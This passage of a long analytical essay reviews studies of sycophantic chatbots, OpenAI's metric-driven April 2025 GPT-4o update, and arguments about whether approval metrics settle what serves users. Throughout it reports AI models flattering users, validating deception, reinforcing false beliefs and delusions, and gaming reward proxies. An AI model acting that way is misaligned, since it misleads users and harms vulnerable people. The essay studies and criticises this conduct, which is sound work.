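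Participants preferred the replies that left them less willing to put things right. They also trusted the competence and morality of the source of those replies roughly 6 to 9% more. Of the letters participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% in the non-sycophantic group contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

Making the replies friendlier or more machine-like did not change how much they shifted people's judgement of the dispute. Telling participants that a person had written the replies, which all came from AI, did not change this effect either. Participants who believed the advice came from AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but it influenced them just as much. A low rating therefore doesn't mean that a reply had no effect.

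Participants also seemed unable to recognise flattery, describing the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often as they did the other one. According to Stanford (2026), one reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, and used neutral, academic-sounding language instead. When a user admitted deceiving a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

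The live chat had no neutral chatbot, so it can't show how much of the effect came from flattery. An earlier version of the paper, released under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so neither could judge the case on its merits. The half-point difference in willingness to repair could mean that flattery made people less willing, that condemnation made them more willing, or both. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral version as a limitation, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

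The missing comparison matters most for the live chat. Outsiders had judged the Reddit disputes, but for the live chat the researchers asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes quarrels, so some of the 800 people had presumably done nothing wrong. If one of them got the condemning chatbot and left intending to apologise, the researchers counted that as the better result. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, but few people would want to use a chatbot that condemns everyone.

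In July, Science published *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in which Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University accepted that the experiments establish a causal link but raised questions about method and interpretation. Cheng and colleagues had measured the models' sycophancy by comparing them with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, they replied that any single human baseline is "an imperfect comparison point", because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. They conceded that people closer to the advice-seeker might have answered differently, and left open whether those answers would have been more like the models'.

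### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports five preregistered studies with 3,075 participants. Unlike the quarrel experiments, it includes a neutral chatbot, which presented several points of view. A second pass removed any validating language left in its replies. Cheng and Lee also worked on this paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier one.

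In the first study, participants valued emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more from friends and family than from AI, but they valued practical information about equally from either. In the next study, people described a problem of their own to one of the chatbots. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated it 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support than others rated the neutral one, and 0.73 higher on recognition, but no higher on information.

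A single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot also made participants expect that getting a friend, partner or relative to understand them would take more effort (0.18 standard deviations), and feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough (0.26). These effects are small. With a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, a random person from the higher-scoring group would outscore a random person from the lower-scoring group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

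In the three-week study, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The topics involved questionable choices, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement with such choices could do harm.

After three weeks, the sycophantic group was almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points narrower on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also less satisfied with its real-world social contact (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), although it spent no less time with other people. The effects on the main outcomes were not concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable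 personalities or high trust in AI.

The researchers think the sycophantic chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. The neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the chatbot, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. In their analysis, this smaller gap accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. This explanation is less certain than the fall itself, because they randomised which chatbot people got but not how understood people felt.

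The researchers named four possible harms in advance as primary outcomes, and the sycophantic group differed significantly from the neutral group on only one, the preference for AI over people as a source of advice. Its members did not feel less understood by other people, become less humble about their opinions, or rate themselves more highly against the average person. The researchers had also registered satisfaction with social contact beforehand, but as an exploratory measure.

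In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. This seems at odds with the quarrel experiments, in which Cheng and colleagues suggested that sycophantic replies work by narrowing users' attention to themselves. Perhaps much of the effect Cheng's team measured came from the condemning chatbot. But the two teams asked different questions, and people can become surer that they are right without blaming the other person more.

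These results give little support to the idea that validation does people lasting good. People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better afterward than those who talked to neutral or challenging ones, found the conversations more helpful, and felt increasingly understood as the weeks went by. Feeling understood by another person tends to go with benefits such as greater humility and closer relationships, but none of these appeared with the chatbot, and the group's emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other groups. Sharma and colleagues mention two other trials of sustained conversation with AI, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to psychological or social health. A pleasant conversation may still be worth having for its own sake, and the flattery does not seem to have harmed the average participant's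 mood over the three weeks.

In the last study, 500 people had three short exchanges with each of the three chatbots, unlabelled and in random order, then picked the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it understood them best and was easier to talk to than the challenging one. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to call its advice the most objective.

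This preference, then, was an accurate measure of how the conversation felt, and it would mislead a developer only if they took it as a judgment of the advice. Releasing the winner to everybody would also give it to the 45% who had preferred something else.

### Heavy use over a month

Before the April update, OpenAI had helped to study engagement, the other kind of measure. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), which OpenAI wrote with the MIT Media Lab, introduced two studies. It came out on 21 March, almost five weeks before the new GPT-4o.

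*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues, so an average over all users would be a poor guide to this group.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages. It measured loneliness, social contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. According to the MIT Media Lab, the trial was designed to test how chatbot features, such as personality, and different types of use affect people. Researchers randomly assigned participants to versions, so the trial can answer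 that question. Heavier use was correlated with worse outcomes, but the trial can't show that it caused them, because participants largely decided for themselves how much to use ChatGPT.

Such a correlation could arise without any harm. Suppose 300 of 1,000 participants are lonely before they start, and 40% of the lonely people become heavy users but only 10% of the others do. Of the 190 heavy users, 120, or 63%, would be lonely, compared with 22% of everybody else, even though ChatGPT had not changed how anyone felt. Comparing people with their own starting point would help, but a breakup in the second week could make someone lonelier and also lead them to use ChatGPT more. Phang and colleagues call the effect of voice conversations "highly nuanced" and say it varied with users' initial emotional state and total use. To settle the matter, researchers would have to assign the amount of use,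 for example by limiting half the participants to ten minutes a day.

The correlation between heavy use and loneliness is awkward for a company that counts daily use as a success, whichever causes the other. If ChatGPT makes people lonelier, heavy use is a bad sign. If lonely people talk to it more, heavy use partly reflects their lives and is little evidence of whether the product is helping. The cause still matters for deciding what to do, because a daily limit would help people whom ChatGPT was making lonelier but might deprive other lonely people of some company.

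### What each study counts as bad for the user

In all of these studies, users like or seek out something that researchers consider bad for them. Approval diverged from benefit only if the researchers are right about what is bad for users.

Of the month-long trial's measures, loneliness is the easiest to defend, since hardly anybody thinks it is good for people. The others need more argument. The term "problematic use" assumes that the use is bad, and emotional dependence isn't always harmful, since most happily married people are emotionally dependent on somebody. A housebound man who talks to ChatGPT for two hours a day might score badly on dependence and still reasonably call it a good month.

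Participants in the three-week study themselves reported lower satisfaction with friends and family, so counting it as a loss doesn't require overruling them. But a lower score can also be more accurate. A woman who gets a patient hearing for the first time may realise how little her husband listens. A product team could report the same 0.37 points as growth, and the narrower gap between chatbot and friends is bad only if friends are the better advisers. The researchers found that the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less prosocial than the other chatbots', which is a reason to prefer friends if their advice would be better.

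Cheng and colleagues treat it as harm when people become surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. But an apology often mainly benefits the person who receives it. A user who never apologises to her sister may be no worse off, in which case her high rating of the chatbot could accurately reflect her own interests. People who think good relationships are part of a good life will agree with Cheng and colleagues, as will hedonists who think unrepaired quarrels make people miserable. Nobody followed the participants long enough to see whether the quarrels had that effect. Feeling more in the right might be an improvement for someone who habitually takes the blame in a bad relationship.

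False belief is the hardest to dispute of the three kinds of harm that Sharma and colleagues describe. Some users who adopted false beliefs lost money, damaged relationships or got into legal trouble after acting on them. They are worse off whether well-being consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or a list of goods. Their approval is the best evidence in any of these studies that users can approve of something that doesn't benefit them, despite the overlap between how researchers found the cases and how users rated them.

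Handing over one's judgement is more debatable. A conversation scores badly if the user regularly asks for moral verdicts, even if the verdicts are right. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values. A religious believer who takes hard decisions to a priest might answer that people discover their values by asking a wiser judge. The researchers allow for some of this, saying that deference is not in itself disempowering and that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer".

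A developer would struggle to follow both papers. Suppose a woman asks whether she was wrong to leave her sister off a wedding guest list. The chatbot that made people more willing to apologise in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would tell her she was. On Sharma and colleagues' scale, a chatbot that keeps giving such verdicts is acting as a moral arbiter, and they would prefer a reply that directs her back to her own values. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often take a neutral reply as approval, so that reply might leave her as sure of herself as flattery would.

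## Does choosing a metric settle a question of value?

Each of those research teams had to decide what is bad for users before it could find that users approve of it, and each explains that decision to some extent in its paper. A developer that releases whichever version scores best on thumbs-up ratings and return rate seems to have made the same kind of decision, though its test results contain only numbers. Whether it has depends on an argument with several steps.

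1. To choose between versions of a model, a developer needs a ranking of them from better to worse.
2. A metric by itself ranks versions only by the quantity it measures. It ranks them by how well they serve users only if a bridge claim is true, namely that the version with the higher score serves users better.
3. The bridge claim is partly evaluative, because it fixes what counts as serving someone, whose judgement of that counts, and over what time.
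4. Nobody can establish the evaluative part from the metric's own data.
5. So a developer that lets the metric decide, and presents the winner as the better version for users, commits itself to an answer to a normative question.
6. In April 2025 OpenAI let its user metrics decide, and nobody argued for the answer.

Philosophers and computer scientists had worked out most of these steps before the update, usually when writing about other subjects, such as happiness surveys, teacher ratings or step counters. Every step is open to at least one good objection, and some of the objections weaken the argument.

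### Whether a launch needs a ranking

A launch decision may require much less than a ranking of versions. OpenAI only had to compare a new version with the one already in ChatGPT, and it could have asked whether the new one was good enough. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes moral views of this "satisficing" kind, which hold that people need enough of certain goods and nobody has to maximise anything. Some versions may also be incomparable. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a single score hides the possibility that people's values have no common scale. A new version that is better at mathematics but less candid might be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the old one overall.

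Both points are fair, and they reduce the first step to the weaker claim that the developer needs a verdict on at least one pair, which is still enough for the rest of the argument. Thresholds can shorten a list of candidates, but they don't pick from what remains. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the choice of HH this way. It stood out on the user metrics from a handful of candidates that all scored well on intelligence and safety. And a developer that thinks two versions can't be compared must still give people one of them. If the two can't be compared, neither is better, so the metric can't show which is, and following it is just a way of making the choice.

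### The metric as evidence

As far as the public accounts show, nobody at OpenAI thought that a user's thumbs-up was the same thing as the user being well served. The company called its offline evaluations a proxy for usefulness and wrote that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. On this view, using a metric doesn't commit anyone to a position on what usefulness is, just as a nurse can read a thermometer without taking a position on what heat is.

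In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, the thing a researcher cares about and often can't observe, from its operationalisation, the way the researcher measures it. Even measuring height requires choices, such as whether shoes count, or whether sitting height matters more for someone who uses a wheelchair.

Their hospital example is closer to ChatGPT. American health systems use computer models to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Many of these models assume that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and use the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. But cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had cost the system much less than white patients with comparable needs. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

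The people who built these models used cost as evidence of illness, presumably without believing that the two were the same, and the harm came through a link they hadn't tested. So treating a metric as evidence still requires a bridge claim, but weakens it from "approval is benefit" to "approval usually goes with benefit". The developer still needs some idea of what benefit is.

Describing the metric as evidence does affect how a developer behaves afterwards. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) uses the title phrase for cases in which a person or group adopts a simplified value from outside, often a number, and lets it dominate their decisions without adapting it. His relatives' friends skipped the opera on a European holiday because it would not add to their step counts. He contrasts them with someone who uses a step count as a proxy, aiming at it for a few months, asking whether she feels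 healthier, and dropping it if she doesn't.

What Nguyen calls application capture falls between these cases. An academic may say throughout his career that he cares about truth and understanding, and mean it, while judging each of his articles by its citations. His stated value hasn't changed, but he now uses citations to decide whether he has lived up to it. This can happen to groups too. The UN committee behind the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, published it with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. Governments largely ignored the report and competed for higher positions, though no reward depended on them.

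By this standard OpenAI's record is mixed. The company said it wanted a model that helps users rather than flatters them, and its vibe check let it compare HH with that aim, but it followed the metrics. It then dropped HH within days despite the A/B results, as a company in charge of its proxy would, though the screenshots may have left it little choice. Nguyen's definition also concerns values that come from outside, and OpenAI chose its own metrics, though it took the method from the rest of its industry. One bad launch is weak evidence of capture, which would take a series of such decisions to show.

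### What the bridge claim takes for granted

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls statements like the bridge claim "mixed claims". A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. For example, researchers can test whether "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" only after they have decided what well-being is. "Versions with a higher thumbs-up rate serve users better" has the same form.

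The choice of metric can reverse the finding. Alexandrova cites work by Kahneman and Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. Researchers who measure life evaluation will conclude that economic growth is good for people, while those who measure emotional well-being may conclude that it isn't, without either group making a mistake with the data.

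The choice of when to measure can do the same. Alexandrova mentions research on divorce, where someone who sees divorce purely as a loss will look for shock and loneliness just after it happens, while someone who thinks it may also change people for the better will follow their ways of coping for much longer. The early measurement isn't wrong, but a researcher who stops there has already partly decided what divorce is. A developer that collects ratings seconds after a reply is in a similar position. The choice of metric also determines whose judgement counts, since a thumbs-up records that of the user who clicked and a vibe check records that of the staff.

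An old proposal would remove these judgements. In 1961 the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel distinguished appraising something, which endorses an ideal, from estimating how far it fits a given ideal, which does not. On his approach, OpenAI's analysts could have reported, "If serving users means giving them replies they approve of, then HH serves users better." That claim is purely empirical, and people with any view of the good life could accept it.

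Alexandrova answers that someone still has to choose what goes after the "if". Analysts can't simply adopt the community's view, because communities disagree. They can't cover every view, because there are too many, including well-being as knowledge of God and well-being as a meditative state. They can't leave the matter to philosophers at the start of a project, because new value questions keep arising in the details of the research. A determined follower of Nagel could accept most of this and publish a long list of conditional findings. That would be reasonable for a scientist, whose readers can decide which condition they accept. A developer can't do the same. ChatGPT's users got HH whether or not they accepted the condition, so by launching it based on that finding, OpenAI acted as though the condition were true.

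### Goodhart's law

On another account, which seems to need no value judgement, the episode was simply Goodhart's law at work, because OpenAI trained a model to earn approval and approval then stopped being a sign of quality. Engineers know many similar cases. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly, collecting a high score without ever finishing the race. He adds that maximising a proxy that is almost right can still be disastrous by the standard its designers cared about. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts judged teachers by their pupils' test scores, teachers began to teach to the test.

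No one needed a theory of what is good to see that the boat was failing. Nearly everyone, including Altman, agreed that HH was failing too, so one could call the episode a measurement error and leave philosophy out of it.

The diagnosis is right, but it assumes an answer to the question at issue, because we can't say that a measure has gone bad without knowing what it was supposed to measure. Suppose, for example, that users' approval of a version equals its usefulness plus its flattery, each in points, and that its benefit to them equals usefulness plus *k* times flattery, where *k* is what a point of flattery is worth to the user. Version A has 6 points of usefulness and 1 of flattery, and version B has 5 of each. Users approve of B more, by 10 to 7.

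| Worth of a point of flattery (*k*) | Benefit of A | Benefit of B | Did approval pick the better version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 5 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 6 | 5 | No |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 7 | 10 | Yes |

B is better whenever *k* exceeds 0.25. The approval data are the same in every row, but in the top two the developer has made the product worse by optimizing for approval, an example of Goodhart's law, while in the bottom two it has made the product better. Part of *k* is a matter of fact, such as whether flattered people go on to lose money or friends. The value of an hour of feeling brilliant, if nothing bad comes of it, is not a matter of fact in the same way.

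Almost everyone agrees about HH, which means that they put *k* well below the line for its worst replies. Alexandrova calls a finding robust when it holds on all the main theories of well-being, and she thinks researchers who have one can stop arguing about definitions. Praising people for stopping their medication is bad for most of them on nearly any theory. For replies like that, Goodhart's law is a sufficient explanation, and the value judgement behind it is too easy to need discussion.

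But the agreement came late and was limited. People in the A/B test had liked HH, so staff who looked only at those results would have seen a success. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that after the release it was OpenAI's most vocal users who hated it. Milder flattery divides people more. OpenAI tolerated GG's, while some users found the less validating GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. People who agree about HH can still disagree about every version between GPT-5 and GG, and for those versions the value of *k* matters.

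### What the ratings leave open

Gabriel bases his version of the fourth step on the distinction between facts and values. We cannot work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because their actions and beliefs could be mistaken. He applies this to methods that train AI systems on human behaviour in the hope of avoiding any explicit choice of principles. These methods still involve such a choice, since somebody has to decide whose behaviour the system should learn from and which examples to leave out.

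Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show the gap in the mathematics that such methods use. They call the dominant approach preferentist. It treats values as preferences, assumes that choices reveal preferences, and counts a system as aligned with a person if it satisfies that person's preferences. In the standard model of choice, the probability of choosing an option *c* is proportional to exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)), where *U*(*c*) is the option's expected utility to the chooser and *β* is how reliably the person chooses options with higher utility. At *β* = 0 they choose at random, and when *β* is large they almost always choose the option with the highest utility.

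Suppose users choose a flattering reply over a candid one 70% of the time. If *β* is 1, the flattering reply is better for them by about 0.85 units of utility. But if *β* is −1, the same 70% means the flattering reply is worse for them by 0.85, because the two negatives cancel, and users usually pick the reply that is worse for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations can't always rule out hypotheses like this one. Collecting more clicks can't show which reading is right, since both predict every click equally well.

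Nobody believes that people generally choose what they like least, but that judgment comes from common sense and from knowing people, not from click data. Common sense is less reassuring about flattery, because almost everyone knows somebody whom praise has misled.

HH won on both clicks and how often people came back, and OpenAI could argue that the two measures support each other. Jacobs and Wallach warn against this inference when nobody has properly validated either measure. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It counts a new arrest as a new crime, so its scores would probably match those of other software that does the same. That match would show nothing about crimes that never lead to an arrest or arrests of innocent people. Likewise, if flattery raises both approval and return, their agreement doesn't show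 that HH was a better model.

Facts from outside the metric's data can do more to inform a judgment of value. Alexandrova points out that developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to a child's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans. Facts about orphans don't logically entail a conclusion about what is good for children, but it would be foolish to reach one without considering them. Similarly, OpenAI staff who had read the strange emails that Altman received in March were better placed to judge what validation is worth than staff who had only seen the A/B results. The fourth step still holds, but only because it is about the metric's own data.

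### If growth drove the decision

The strongest objection concerns motive. OpenAI may have had no view about what serves users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company was under enormous pressure to justify its valuation and had hired thousands of people, many from technology giants whose products are designed to keep people at a screen. If OpenAI picked HH because it would bring users back, and returning users are good for business, then the bridge claim played no part in the choice.

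It is hard to know how far this is true of the April launch. The return rate was important by then, which makes the motive plausible, but the reporters don't quote anyone saying that the company launched HH for growth.

OpenAI's private motives also matter less than how it defended its choice in public. It explained the launch by citing positive signals from users who had tried the model, and added that it builds its models "for our users". Its spokesperson defended the return rate by saying that people come back because ChatGPT is useful, which is a bridge claim. Because OpenAI defended its choice as good for users, it has to justify the claim that the metric tracks what is good for them, just as a mayor who opens a hospital to win votes still has to explain whether the town needed one.

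This is why the fifth step includes the condition that the developer presents the winner as better for users. The argument would fail at the second step for a company that said openly, "we release whatever brings people back." That company would face a different normative question, about how far a business may pursue growth that harms its customers in ways they don't notice.

Growth may also help explain why nobody raised the question. When one number stands for both revenue and usefulness, people who care about either have reason to be pleased when it rises, and no one has a particular reason to ask whether revenue and usefulness have diverged.

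### The rule OpenAI already had

One could argue that OpenAI had already settled the value question with the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy and lacked only a test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had named the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, that Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and that some experts found it astounding that OpenAI didn't already have one. On this view, OpenAI failed to enforce its own rule, and the remedy is the one it chose, making sycophancy evaluations part of its launch process.

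This objection defeats the sixth step as it stands. Somebody had already said what serves users, and that answer was roughly the opposite of the one the launch implied. The step has to be narrowed to the claim that nobody argued users' approval should outrank the Spec when the two conflict. The launch raised that conflict, between the testers and the users. OpenAI's account of how it reviewed models mentions no rule for such a case. OpenAI announced one a week later, when it committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. A better test would probably have caught HH, but the new rule is a decision about which kind of evidence should prevail.

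Even the narrower claim rests on published accounts, and staff may have argued the point at length in meetings that no one has described. OpenAI's summary suggests they did not, because it presents the decision as a choice between good results and "subjective flags", but a summary can leave out a lot.

Enforcing a written value also involves a value judgment. Gabriel questions what he calls the simple thesis, that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a total, so he expects it to suit rights and firm constraints less well than moral theories that also maximise something. "Don't be sycophantic" reads like a constraint, but in OpenAI's training, agreement with the Spec is one weighted consideration among several, so enough user approval can outweigh a breach of the rule. The weights therefore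 determine how much flattery is acceptable for a given gain in approval, and no passage in the Spec specifies that tradeoff.

Like OpenAI, alignment researchers often leave their value choices unstated. The review *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* annotated 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

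### Would any amount of data settle it?

Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disputes about measurement from disputes about values. People who share an understanding of something may still disagree about how to measure it. When they disagree about what the thing is, their dispute is about values, even if they argue in statistical terms.

Their main example is the dispute over whether the COMPAS software is fair. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Northpointe, its maker, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims can be true. Suppose 60 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. The software labels 50 people in the first group as high risk, of whom 40 reoffend, and 25 in the second, of whom 20 reoffend. The label is 80% accurate in both groups, but it is wrongly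 applied to 10 of the 40 people in the first group who don't reoffend (25%) and only 5 of the 70 in the second (7%). People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the software is fair.

This suggests a test for any question a developer faces, which is to ask how much it would help to have all the data anyone could want, including how each user's life would go with each version of the model. The question is empirical if the data would answer it, normative if the data would make no difference, and mixed if the data would narrow it but leave something to decide. This sense of "mixed" is slightly broader than Alexandrova's. The table applies the test to nine questions that OpenAI faced, openly or not, between the decision to launch HH and its post of 2 May.

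| Question | What data could settle | What would remain to decide | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did people in the A/B test prefer HH's replies? | All of it | Nothing | Empirical |
| Would HH's higher return rate last for months? | All of it | Nothing | Empirical |
| Did the thumbs-up signal make the model flatter more? | All of it, given an agreed measure of flattery | Nothing | Empirical |
| Was HH too sycophantic to keep? | How often it praised and gave way, and what happened to users | How much praise is too much | **Mixed** |
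| Does a higher return rate show that HH served users better? | Why people came back, and how they fared | What counts as faring well, and over what time | **Mixed** |
| Should the testers' doubts outweigh the A/B result? | How often such doubts had predicted trouble | What counts as trouble | **Mixed** |
| Should OpenAI restore GG or an older version? | How much better GG was at science and coding, and how much more it flattered | How much flattery those gains are worth | **Mixed** |
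| Should the rollback be immediate or take a day? | The risk of breaking the service | How bad an outage is compared with another day of flattery | **Mixed** |
| If a user is pleased by a reply that the Spec forbids, whose verdict should count? | Very little | Nearly all of it | Normative |

The question about the testers is the one OpenAI described itself as asking, and its wording made the question look like an empirical one about which group gave the more reliable signal. Data could settle that if the testers and the users had been estimating the same thing. OpenAI could count how often vibe checks had foreseen problems in past launches, but someone would first have to decide which outcomes were problems. That decision would determine how to count a launch that users loved and testers disliked.

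A survey asking OpenAI's users whose verdict they want to count would be well worth having, but it would not settle the last question. Gabriel's point still applies, since the respondents could be mistaken. And a company that treats the majority's answer as final has already assumed an answer to the question, by deciding that users' verdicts should count.

The test is hard to apply in practice because no one ever has all the data. Angry arguments about values sometimes end when someone checks the facts. People who disagree about whether to keep HH may have different values or different guesses about what will happen to its users, and it is hard to tell which while the facts are missing.

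A question that mixes facts and values can still be easy. If engineers could have restored an older version instantly with no risk to the service, nobody would have had to weigh an outage against a day of flattery. If GG, the March version, had been more sycophantic than the version before it and no better at science and coding, OpenAI could have gone back further without giving anything up. OpenAI has not published how much GG gained or how much more it flattered, so outsiders can't tell whether restoring it was an easy choice.

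## Rare harms, averages and how much evidence should stop a launch

After choosing a metric, a developer still has two value choices to make. It must decide how to combine results from different users, because an average can let small pleasures for many people outweigh grave harms to a few. It must also decide how strong a warning has to be to override good test results. Both choices matter more at ChatGPT's size, because a harm that affects one user in a thousand affects hundreds of thousands of people.

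### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that, of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Hill and Valentino-DeVries calculate that 0.07% is about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. Each 0.15% would be about 1.2 million, but the groups overlap, so the figures can't be added to get a total.

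These estimates are rough. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures rare conversations can greatly change the numbers. It also has to accept false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, much as a test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They thought constant validation was most dangerous for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population.

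None of these figures shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some users were already unwell, and some turned to it for that reason. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 young people in which 13% had asked generative AI for mental health advice. It adds that a causal link is hard to establish and that the companies' secrecy makes the problem worse. OpenAI's estimates also date from after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, so they don't show how common these signs were while HH, the April version, was in use.

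The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters can count only the cases they hear about, so nobody can turn this number into a rate. The Times reports that such conversations continued through the spring and summer, but HH was available for only a few days, so the count is little evidence about HH in particular. Digital Trends relays a later Wall Street Journal tally of at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025, and notes that these links don't establish cause.

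Hospital records bear more directly on cause. According to *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched patients' records for mentions of AI. They identified 28 patients whose condition had worsened through contact with a chatbot, or 0.013% of everyone who had received psychiatric care there. The chatbot had reinforced already distorted ideas in 18 cases and seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

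Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that about 61% of the 28 patients were having their first episode of psychosis, which suggests that such patients may be especially vulnerable. Most of the recorded interactions came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024, but chatbots were also gaining users then. The count of 28 is probably too low, because doctors note chatbot use only if it comes up. It is also difficult to judge from notes whether a chatbot caused a delusion or merely accompanied it.

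### What an average hides

Suppose an update gives 9,990 of 10,000 users one unit of enjoyment each, but the other ten lose 500 units each because they become convinced of something false and act on it. The total is 9,990 − 5,000 = +4,990, so the average gain is about half a unit per user and the update looks like an improvement. The average would turn negative only if each of the ten lost more than 999 units. In an average, enough small pleasures will outweigh any finite harm.

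Many people find averaging unacceptable when the harm is grave, because they think no number of pleasant compliments could justify causing someone to lose their grip on reality. Defenders of averaging can reply that societies already accept such trades when they allow faster driving or approve medicines with rare fatal side effects. They could also say that a developer who refused every trade could never release a model to hundreds of millions of people. They are right that some trade is unavoidable, but that doesn't settle how much enjoyment is worth how much harm, and a medicine such as a painkiller gives its users something more valuable than a compliment.

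A patient who takes a painkiller accepts the risk of a side effect and also gets the pain relief. ChatGPT is similar if every user has the same small chance of harm in return for pleasanter conversations. But if everyone in OpenAI's 0.07% came from a tenth of users who were prone to delusional thinking, the weekly rate would be 0.7% in that tenth and zero among everyone else. Most users would then enjoy the conversations at almost no risk, while the vulnerable users would often not know that they were the ones at risk.

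Thumbs ratings are worse than an average of how well people fare, because a thumbs-down for a ruined month counts the same as one for a disappointing haiku. If all ten people in the example clicked thumbs-down and everyone else clicked thumbs-up, the approval rate would still be 99.9%. Some of the ten might even click thumbs-up, as the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs often did.

Preference tests can also miss benefits that only a few users need. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are part of its work on recognising risks of self-harm or violence that become clear only over time. In internal tests on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with the summaries and replies without them. This suggests that protecting a few people doesn't make the product worse for the rest. But a developer that relied on the preference test alone would have had no reason to add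 the feature, and would see no change in the results if someone removed it.

A developer could avoid averaging by setting a limit on grave harm and comparing only the versions that stay within it. It would have to choose the limit and would need a trial that could show whether a version exceeded it.

### Why a small trial misses a rare harm

Suppose a model has OpenAI's 0.07% rate of possible psychosis or mania, and an update raises the rate by half, to 0.105%. This increase is invented, and nobody knows whether HH had any such effect. In a trial that gives each version to 10,000 people, the developer should expect 7 cases with the old version and 10 or 11 with the new one. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √(7 + 10.5), or about 4.2, which is more than the expected difference of 3.5. The new version would produce fewer cases than the old one about one time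 in six.

The usual formula for the number of people each version needs, when the event is rare, is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

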